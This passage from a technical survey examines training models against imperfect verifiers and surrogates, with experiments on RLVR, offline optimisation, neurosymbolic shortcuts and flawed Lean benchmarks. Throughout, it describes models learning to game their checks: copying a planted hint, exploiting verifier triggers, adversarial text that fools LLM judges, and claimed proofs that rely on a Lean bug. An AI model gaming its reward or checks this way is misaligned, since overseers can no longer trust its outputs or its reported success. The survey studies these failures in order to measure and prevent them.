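Gupta and Joshi argue that most apparent contradictions in this research disappear when the studies are sorted by type of error. The following table sorts the experiments above in this way.

| Error | What the model can do about it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | Nothing | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
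| Correct answers rejected for their form | Change the form | Delay, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| Wrong answers accepted on particular questions | Repeat the mistake on those questions | Little effect, or a gradual loss |
| Wrong answers accepted for a feature that any answer can have | Use the feature everywhere | Plateau or collapse |

Most of the evidence that an imperfect verifier is good enough comes from the first row, and most of the evidence for collapse from the last. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, and Egashira and colleagues confirm that random errors do little lasting harm, so the two sides agree on this central point more than their titles suggest.

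Some results still do not fit. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The model's strength also matters, because a weak model may never produce the output that triggers a fault in the check, even if a stronger one finds it quickly.

The classification is also easier to apply after training than before, because researchers often learn that an error is exploitable when a model exploits it. Conditional advantage could give earlier warning, but calculating it requires the true verdicts and a guess about which feature to examine.

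Undecidable constraints make this even harder. J counts only programs that are known to halt or known not to, so it could stay high while training moved the network towards undecided programs that a learned termination check wrongly accepts.

### Climbing a learned model

In RLVR, a model has to produce an exploitable answer by chance before training can reinforce it. A differentiable surrogate removes that limit, because its gradient can lead the network towards outputs that nobody has tried. The closest parallel is offline model-based optimisation, in which engineers search for a better design, such as a molecule or a robot part, using only a fixed set of designs with measured values. They fit a neural network to these measurements and then change a design step by step along the network's gradient.

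Suppose the true value of a design x is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1, and all the measured designs lie between 0 and 0.5. The straight line 1.5x fits them well, with an error of at most 0.0625. Its slope is positive everywhere, so gradient ascent on the line never stops increasing x.

| x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3 |

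Following the surrogate helps at first, then destroys everything it gained, while the predicted value keeps improving.

Real surrogates fail less regularly, but researchers treat the problem as normal. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) reports that inaccurate predictions are frequent along the optimisation path. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains why having many variables makes this worse. Valid designs occupy only a thin part of the space, so a surrogate that overestimates designs elsewhere leads the search to invalid ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) concludes that success depends on how reliable the surrogate is at the designs the search visits, which average accuracy on the original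 data doesn't measure.

Most remedies in this field make the surrogate more cautious. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains it to give low values to the designs that gradient ascent would reach, and limits the search to the number of steps used in training. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) penalises surrogates that are too sensitive to small changes, which improved results by up to 9.6%.

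Exploiting an imperfect check does not always ruin the result. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies plain gradient ascent to a surrogate that predicts how strongly a DNA sequence activates a gene. As expected, the surrogate's predictions kept rising and diverged from those of a more trusted model, but the sequences were still good. The paper suggests that this may be a property of the data and leaves the explanation to future work.

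The neurosymbolic systems described earlier carry less of this risk than an offline optimiser, which gets no new measurements. A-NeSI keeps refitting its surrogate around the classifier's current outputs, and the exact program supplies new labels whenever it needs them. The Mario level generator is closer to the offline setting because its learned path checker was trained in advance on data from two levels. Its levels improved greatly, as measured by the game-playing agent, but about three in ten remained unplayable, and the learned checker may have wrongly accepted some of those.

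### Mostly Qwen models, mostly mathematics

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the models exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and verifier. Results from Qwen models may not carry over to other families, since in the random-reward experiments they improved when trained on rewards that did little for Llama or OLMo.

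The survey covers language models that learn from verdicts on finished answers, and the design studies optimise individual designs rather than the weights of a network. Neither covers networks trained on the gradient of a learned constraint check, so researchers must still largely infer from these two fields how often such a network learns its surrogate's errors.

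## How much exact checking an approximate signal needs

Designers who cannot run the exact check at every training step can often still run it occasionally. Some researchers hold that a few exact checks make an approximate signal safe to train on, while others doubt it, because the network can keep exploiting the signal between checks. Whether a few checks are enough depends largely on what designers use them for. They can correct the rewards during training, supply new labels for the surrogate, or screen finished outputs.

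### Why some exact checks are necessary

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that even a complete record of training is not enough to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B, and only one of them is correct. The rewards are the same whichever it is, so training and its record are the same too. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee that it will make wrong answers rarer without making correct ones rarer, because an update that makes B less likely helps if B is wrong but does harm if B is correct.

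The theorem does not rule out using outside knowledge. Someone who notices that most accepted outputs are empty knows from understanding the task, not from the rewards, that those outputs are wrong.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier part was wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When an exact check also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, and auditing all of them gave 97.2%.

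The method uses the audits to adjust the training update. It calculates which change to the network would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as Moya and colleagues assume, making accepted errors rarer at a fixed acceptance rate makes correct answers more common.

Their guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the network produces. Auditing a quarter was probably enough here because most of the errors had the same source, the hint. If a network produced many kinds of error that the verifier accepted, a random audit would find the common ones first and could miss a rare one until it became more common.

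### Exact rewards at some steps

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on their arithmetic task, switching between a faulty verifier and an exact one. When they used the exact verifier at one step in ten, faults that had made accuracy level off too early delayed its rise instead of stopping it. Another fault had made accuracy collapse. The same schedule slowed that collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the exact verifier at every second step. Over 500 steps of 256 answers each, the two schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 exact checks.

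In most cases the exact steps did not stop the models from using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once the faulty verifier accepted every answer, the models learned only from the exact steps.

A designer usually doesn't know in advance whether a fault will cause a plateau or a collapse, so running the exact check on one step in ten is not a safe rule. Both schedules also come from faults that the researchers built into a single task.

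Another way to reduce the number of exact checks is to check only one answer per question. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, had a model write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, without using the answer key. Their system translated the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement, then searched for a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts. If it found one, the answers that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0.

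If the prover finds no proof, the answer may be wrong or just hard to prove, and the system still has to assign rewards. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of doing this and reported the average score for each over nine benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer rewarded, no proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
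| Proofs; if none, no reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proofs; if none, majority answer rewarded | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proofs; if none, other answers compared (JURY-RL) | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL came within 0.2 points of training with true labels on the first model and matched or slightly beat it on the other two. On both Qwen models, rewarding an unproved majority answer worked worse than using no proofs at all. A failed proof is some evidence against the majority answer, and rewarding the answer anyway ignores that evidence.

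JURY-RL instead slightly penalises the unproved majority and ranks the remaining answers by how often they occur. Suppose five of the eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9. The rewards are then about −0.002 for each 12, 0.108 for each 15 and −0.204 for the 9. They sum to zero but differ, so the model can learn from the question. The method rewards 15 without any evidence that it is correct, and the justification for doing so is the benchmark results.

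The check also made errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the translation into Lean, since a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't establish the answer to the original. The system found proofs for 53.0% of majority answers at the start of training and 70.7% by the last measurement. Training with this imperfect check, which left many questions unsettled, still matched training with true labels, at least on mathematics problems of this kind.

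The choice of which problems to label also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained on its own majority answers, with true labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the method selected the problems to label, but not when they were chosen at random.

### Correcting for known error rates

A small set of exact checks can also be used to estimate how often the verifier errs. For a verifier with random errors, the average reward is the false-positive rate for a wrong answer, and higher by J for a correct one. The correction, borrowed from work on noisy labels, reverses this:

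corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted answer then counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. On average, a correct answer gets 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same averages a perfect verifier would give.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to come after normalisation. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small. If J is 0.1, the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 10 instead of 1.

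*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data. Correcting for these errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on programming. Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, use a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which is estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. With real verifiers, this version gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

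These corrections assume that errors are equally likely on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested one of them and other proposed improvements to GRPO with an answer key in which half the answers were a model's own mistakes. None did clearly better than plain GRPO, and all stayed more than 3% below training on clean data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

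Rescaling all the rewards by the same factor cannot correct this kind of error, because J is 1 on questions where the key is right and negative where it is wrong. Questions with wrong keys would still push the model in the wrong direction.

Exact checks can do more good if they are used to repair the labels. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples sampled from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original sample gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected one. For program tests, Gupta and Joshi report that auditing 16 programs per task could predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded output.

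### Refreshing the surrogate

A learned surrogate becomes less reliable as the network's outputs move away from the surrogate's training examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends updating the surrogate and the network together. A-NeSI and counterexample-guided training do something similar.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested this on mathematics with a learned reward model and a rule-based program. The program is cautious. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers. During training, the method selects an answer that the program accepts and has a language model rewrite it so that it reaches a wrong result. It then updates the reward model with the loss

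−log σ(R(correct answer) − R(wrong answer))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is small when the correct answer scores much higher.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Reward model, frozen | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, updated | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

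The table gives an average of 38.9% for the frozen model, but the five benchmark scores behind that figure average only 29.2%, so the model did even more damage than the table suggests. The rewards it gave rose to nearly 1 during training while accuracy on a test set collapsed.

On a fixed benchmark, the updated reward model's accuracy stayed around 89.7%, almost the same as the frozen model's 89.4%. These scores were practically no help in predicting that one of the models would ruin training.

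Updating clearly prevented the collapse, but the result was only half a point better than using the program alone. The case for this method is stronger when the exact check settles too few outputs to train on directly. A termination prover, for example, gives reliable proofs but leaves many programs unsettled. It could supply positive examples (programs proven to halt) and negative ones (programs proven to loop).

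Refreshing a surrogate does not remove errors that nobody has found yet. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for short pieces of text that made a language-model judge accept wrong answers. Retraining the judge on this text reduced the average number of false positives during later training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused. But when they repeated the search on the retrained judges, they found new text that made the judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. One round of retraining was enough for those training runs, but a stronger model or a longer run might discover the text found in the second search.

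### Filtering finished outputs

One can also run the exact check only after training and discard every output that fails. If a fraction v of the outputs is valid, the generator needs 1/v attempts on average to produce a valid one.

In the Mario experiment in *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, 71.6% of levels were playable after training with the learned path checker and 9.8% without it. The generator trained with the checker therefore needs about 1.4 attempts per playable level on average, and the one trained without it needs about 10. For a 95% chance of at least one playable level, the generator trained with the checker needs 3 attempts and the other needs 30.

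Generating a level takes about 40 milliseconds, so the exact check probably takes up most of the total time. If the check took ten seconds, producing a playable level would take about 14 seconds with the first generator and 102 seconds with the second. The surrogate's errors would add time, but users would still receive only playable levels because the exact check filters out the rest. The paper recommends validating every output in applications where invalid ones are unsafe.

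An imperfect filter lets some invalid levels through, and it lets more through when the generator is poor. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 5% of invalid levels and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. Of the levels that pass, 98% are valid with the first generator but only 67% with the second. Training and filtering therefore complement each other.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses Lean to filter mathematical answers. If the system proves one of the candidate answers within eight attempts, it returns that answer; otherwise it returns the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of a weak model from 52.9% to as much as 59.8%, but added at most 0.6 points for a stronger model whose majority answers were already 94.1% correct. Between 0.7% and 1.2% of the proved answers were wrong because the formal statement did not match the problem.

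No exact filter exists for an undecidable property. A partial filter can keep only the outputs that some tool proves correct, which takes 1/(v × s) attempts on average, where v is the share of outputs that are valid and s is the share of valid outputs that the tool can prove. If 70% of a network's programs halt and the tool can prove 90% of those, each accepted program takes about 1.6 attempts. If training moves the network towards programs that are hard to analyse and s falls to 5%, the filter still accepts only programs that halt, but it rejects 95% of the programs that do, and each accepted program takes about 29 attempts.

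### What the filter leaves in the network

Critics of relying on a final filter object that it removes bad outputs but does not change what the network has learned. For example, the digit-replacing model trained without audits was correct 2.2% of the time, so with a filter it would still need about 45 attempts per correct answer.

Training on a bad signal can also remove good outputs that the filter would have found. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, measures what a perfect filter could achieve with k attempts. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on an entirely wrong answer key beat the untrained model when each had one attempt. With several attempts, it did up to 6.1% worse, so someone with an exact filter would have been better off using the untrained model.

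Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On five mathematics benchmarks with 4 to 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 49.6% before training. Training that rewarded unproved majority answers lowered this to 30.9%, while JURY-RL raised it to 59.4%.

The harm may extend beyond the filtered task to behaviour that a filter for one constraint does not check. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update for one prompt can affect the others. It also cites a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which exploiting rewards in production training led to broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour in other situations.

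How much this objection matters depends on the network's purpose. If a generator only makes game levels and an exact check screens every one, the flaws it has learned waste time and may reduce variety. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose language model, because users will give it tasks that the exact check does not cover.

Filtering can prevent unwanted behavior from spreading when one model's outputs become another's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on data in which only 1.2% of examples exploited the reward. Two began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Using an exact check to remove the exploiting examples beforehand prevented this.

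### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the network's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Rates from a fixed benchmark are not enough, as the frozen reward model in *Cooper* shows. A single measurement at the start also misses errors that become more common during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked such errors by comparing the training verifier with a panel of stronger models. According to Gupta and Joshi, of the requirements that a weak medical verifier newly credited, 39% were credited wrongly early in training and 65% later.

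Measuring both rates takes a modest number of exact checks, as long as some of them are on rejected outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of outputs at the end of training. Exact checks on 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs find that 20 of the accepted outputs and 95 of the rejected ones are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 × 0.80 = 72% | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% |
| Wrong | 0.9 × 0.20 = 18% | 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% |

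The false-positive rate is 18/27.5, or 65%, and the false-negative rate is 0.5/72.5, or 0.7%. The verifier was accepting most wrong outputs, but someone who saw only that 80% of accepted outputs were correct might think it was fairly good.

A study should also report the uncertainty that a small sample leaves. Zhu and Kang found no errors in a sample of 100 verdicts from a language-model judge, and concluded with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, again with no errors.

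Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the true reward alongside the training reward, results from several random seeds, and scores for both the final and the best version of the network. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) follows the first recommendation by running an exact verifier on every output while training a model against deliberately degraded verifiers. Its results show that the training reward can be too low as well as too high. In two runs with one degraded verifier, the training reward ended at 0.62 and 0.46, although the model's true scores on new cases were 0.88 and 0.84.

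If the constraint is undecidable, the exact check will leave some of the sampled outputs unsettled. A study should report the share of unsettled outputs at the start and end of training, along with the range of possible error rates. If 10 of 100 accepted programs in the sample provably loop and another 15 remain unsettled, the error rate among those 100 is between 10% and 25%.

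## Whether an exact signal would be enough

Measuring a surrogate's errors against an exact check is useful only if the check captures what the designers want, and often it does not. Advocates of surrogates can therefore argue that exactness may matter less than its supporters think, because a network trained with an error-free signal could still satisfy the rule and produce something useless. This can happen in three ways. The network can avoid the situations the rule covers, it can apply the rule to the wrong concepts, or the formal rule can differ from what its author meant.

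### Obeying a rule by never triggering it

The statement "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested whether networks satisfy such a statement by predicting that P is false. They removed the labels of all the 6s from a set of handwritten digits and instead gave the network the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by classifying the original as a 6 or by not classifying the rotated image as a 9.

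| Training | Accuracy | 6s on which the rule holds | 6s recognised as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Semantic loss is an exact signal, yet training with it led the network to satisfy the rule without recognising any 6s, and accuracy fell. The accuracy figures evidently cover all ten digits, since a network that never outputs "6" can still get about 90% right.

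The cause is the imbalance between slopes described earlier for the raven rule, which the network's last layer makes worse. Suppose the network gives probability p = 0.3 to "the rotated image is a 9" and q = 0.01 to "the original is a 6", which is low because no labelled image is a 6. The rule holds with probability 1 − p(1 − q) = 0.703, with slopes of −0.99 for p and 0.3 for q. The last layer turns raw scores into probabilities, and a probability x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) per unit of its raw score. The slopes for the raw scores are therefore −0.99 × 0.21 = −0.208 and 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.003, so the push away from "9" is 70 times as strong as the push towards "6".

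Li and colleagues give each side of an "or" its own weight. The rule is equivalent to "not P or Q", and its loss becomes

τ × violation of "not P" + (1 − τ) × violation of Q

where training adjusts τ between 0 and 1 along with the network. DL2 multiplies the two violations, so its push towards Q fades as the network comes closer to satisfying "not P". With the weighted sum, the push remains as long as τ is below 1. But a network that never calls the rotated image a 9 still has a loss of zero, at τ = 1. The method makes training less likely to end there, without ruling it out.

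Vanishing pipes in Super Mario levels have the same cause. Each clause of the pipe rule applies only if a certain tile is present, so a level without pipes satisfies them all. Two of the clauses require a top-left tile to have a top-right tile beside it and a body-left tile below it. If the generator gives the top-left tile a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.4, both clauses hold with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.412. The slope of this result is −0.84 with respect to the top-left tile's probability and 0.28 with respect to each of the others. The exact gradient therefore pushes the generator more strongly towards removing the pipe than towards completing it.

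*Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* addressed this problem by delaying the constraint and gradually strengthening it, as described earlier. The researchers chose the highest final weight that kept at least 80% of the pipe tiles an unconstrained generator produces. In effect, they added a requirement that the formula did not contain. The constrained generator still produced 18% fewer pipe tiles, and the added requirement limited how strongly the researchers could enforce the rule.

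A generator can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose by repeating outputs. The same paper cites an earlier molecule generator whose outputs were 97.4% chemically valid but only 2.4% distinct.

### The right sums from the wrong digits

Many neurosymbolic systems use a network to recognise concepts, such as digits, and fixed rules to compute an answer from them, such as a sum. The training data usually label only the answer. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) define a reasoning shortcut as a case in which the system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but gets the concepts wrong. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from vacuous satisfaction, because the network does use the rule, but with a different meaning from the intended one.

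*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example in which a network has to learn the digits 0 to 3 from two kinds of training sum, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Suppose the network reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

| Images | Correct sum | Swapped network's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 (training) | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 1 and 2 (training) | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
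| 1 and 1 (new) | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

If the network is certain of its readings, the weighted model count on the training data is 1 and semantic loss is zero. There is no gradient to correct the swap, and more examples of the same two sums would not help. If each digit must have a different name, eight ways of naming the four digits fit the training sums, and only one is right. Labelling the images of 1 settles 1 and 2, but 0 and 3 can still trade places, so two ways remain. (The paper gives four, which is the count if two digits may share a name.)

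In this example, more varied sums would solve the problem. In other tasks, shortcuts can remain even when the training data contain every possible input. Marconato and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network that reads both bits together could map the four possible pairs to four readings in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Sixteen of these always give the right label, and fifteen of those sixteen are shortcuts. If the network must read each bit separately with the same classifier, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

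A 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that if the rules allow several combinations of concepts to produce the same label, and the network can represent any function, then some version of the network has zero error on the labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts, regardless of the amount of training data. Choosing between exact probability and differentiable logic also does not remove shortcuts in which the network is certain of its wrong concepts, because standard versions of both give the same answer when the inputs are certain.

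In some tasks, a network that gets the sums right must also get the digits right. The full digit-addition task, with one classifier for all digits, is an example because training includes pairs of equal digits, whose sums 0, 2, 4, ..., 18 all differ. A network that consistently read 4 as 5 would answer 10 for two 4s instead of 8. When each repeated digit gives a different sum, the error on the digits is at most of the order of the k-th root of the error on the sums, where k is the number of digits added. For k = 2, this bound allows an error of roughly 10% on the digits, up to a constant factor, when the error on the sums is 1%. Exclusive-or does not meet the condition because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

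Shortcuts do no harm if users need only the answers and the data resembles the training data. They can cause harm when someone reuses the concepts for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, but its network labels pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers transfer the network to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when there are pedestrians in the road.

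### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes. The network assigns a new image to the concept whose prototypes it most resembles. The survey by Marconato and colleagues records which remedies have prevented all shortcuts on which tasks.

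| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Logic tasks with images | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for concepts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prototypes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concepts inferred backwards from the answer | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Spreading predictions evenly over concepts | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Redrawing the image from the concepts | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Training on several tasks at once | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

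Researchers tried four remedies on driving scenes, the task where wrong concepts would matter most, and none was enough. Even concept labels can fail in principle, because a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations and still misread the others. Requiring the network to redraw the image penalises it for giving two digits the same name, but not for swapping their names, because the part that redraws the image can learn the swapped names too.

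An extra rule can also exclude fewer wrong readings than expected. Marconato and colleagues consider training on two examples, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Many wrong readings fit, such as 3 and 6 for the first pair and 1 and 4 for the second. They suggest also requiring the correct products, 20 and 6, and state that only the correct reading then remains. But swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves every sum and product unchanged. Excluding that swap requires a rule that depends on the order of the digits, such as which one is larger.

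A program can search for such oversights before training. Takemura and colleagues use a solver to look for any assignment of concepts, other than the intended one, that satisfies the constraints. If it finds one, their repair method adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again. Checking only for swaps of two concepts would miss cases where three or more trade places in a cycle. They prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, the same difficulty as computing the exact training signal. The method also needs the intended assignment as input, so only someone who already knows what the concepts should mean can use it to test a specification.

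When nobody has labelled the concepts, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing their readings. If many shortcuts exist, the networks will probably learn different ones, and their readings will differ. Matching readings are only weak evidence that the networks have avoided shortcuts, because they may all have learned the same one.

### Proving a statement that nobody meant

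Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose someone wants to know whether n − 3 is at least 0 for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The answer is no, because 2 − 3 is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. But if the formal statement declares n a natural number and uses natural-number subtraction, the statement is true, and a network that proves it earns a full reward. Lean similarly defines division by zero to give zero.

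Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their programs checked 13 versions of these collections, with 10,318 problems in total, many counted more than once. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction. Not all of these are errors. On one collection, a language model that reviewed the context dismissed about a third of the warnings.

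The programs proved the defect in 398 of the findings, for example by finding a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. About half of these concern a single collection whose files declare statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A prover can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, which is a loophole in the test and not a mistranslation. The remaining 200 or so are defects of other kinds, and that count still includes duplicates. The true number of mistranslations could be much higher, because programs cannot detect most differences in meaning.

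Misstatements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In training, a model learns nothing from an impossible statement, because every attempt fails. If a statement is too weak, the model is rewarded for solving an easier problem. For example, the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he intended.

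A correct statement can also be irrelevant. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a mathematics project that received a contribution containing 21 auxiliary theorems. Lean's kernel had accepted them all, but none lay on the path to the project's target, which remained unproved. The AI agent involved had spent several turns on lemmas that treated 1,152 as the number of input vectors, when it was the number of coefficients in a polynomial.

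### Failures of the specification and failures of the check

All these cases are specification errors, meaning that the formal rule differs from the intention. A checking error occurs when the verdict differs from the formal rule. The two kinds of error need different tests and repairs.

| | Specification error | Checking error |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A level without pipes satisfies the pipe rule | A learned path checker accepts a level with no path |
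| How to find it | Inspect accepted outputs, try special cases, reuse the concepts in a new task | Compare verdicts with an exact check |
| How to repair it | Change the rule or label the concepts | Improve or replace the check |

Lean has had both a software bug and misstated problems. In versions before 4.20.0, a command named "apply?" could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, but misstated problems are a separate fault that has to be corrected in the statements themselves.

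Finding specification errors takes judgement about meaning, and automating that judgement reintroduces an imperfect check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses an AI auditor to compare each formal statement with the original paper, test special cases of the definitions, and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. On 92 problems, many with known errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. They recommend that people make the final decision.

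Verifier error rates do not always separate the two kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive relative to the reward the designer intends, so their rate can include both. In the logic task where models listed labels instead of finding a rule, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard problems, and checking the labels more accurately would not have lowered that figure.

The defence of surrogates is therefore right that an exact signal is not enough, but approximate signals are not necessarily as good. A surrogate trained on the results of an exact check learns the specification's errors and adds its own. For example, if a task allows two digits to be swapped, A-NeSI's training signal does not discourage the swap any more than exact inference does.

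The defence is stronger when the surrogate learns from people instead of from the formal rule. The proof grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from experts' scores, so it never depended on a translation into Lean. The discriminator in the Mario experiment learned from real levels, and presumably helped keep pipes in the generated levels because levels without pipes look unusual. Such surrogates can detect failures that an exact check of the wrong rule would miss, although a network in training can still exploit their errors.

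### What an exact check adds

Those who want exactness can reply that an exact check at least shows whether the rule or the surrogate is at fault. Suppose a surrogate accepts 100 outputs and a person finds 30 of them useless. Without an exact check, nobody knows whether to rewrite the rule or retrain the surrogate. If an exact check rejects 12 of the 30, the surrogate was wrong about those 12. The other 18 satisfy the rule as written, so the fault there is in the rule.

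For example, Aristotle's proof of the Erdős problem was surprisingly easy, and because Lean had checked it, the natural place to look for an error was the problem's statement. If a learned grader had accepted an equally short proof written in ordinary language, a grading error would have been just as likely. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the same project exposed a missing assumption in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480. Exact checkers can also find some specification errors directly, as the machine-checked counterexamples in the Lean audit show.

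This is a good argument for having an exact check, but a weaker one for using it at every training step. In the example, 30 exact checks after training were enough to separate the two kinds of error. A designer could train on a surrogate and run the exact check only on outputs that a person has judged useless.

When a constraint is undecidable, the available methods cannot always show whether a useless output breaks the rule or satisfies a rule that was poorly specified. Suppose they show that 12 of the 30 useless outputs break the rule and 10 satisfy it, but cannot settle the other 8. Then between 10 and 18 of the failures come from the specification. A certificate can settle some of the remaining cases, but it proves only the formal property, so someone still has to judge whether that property is the one they wanted.
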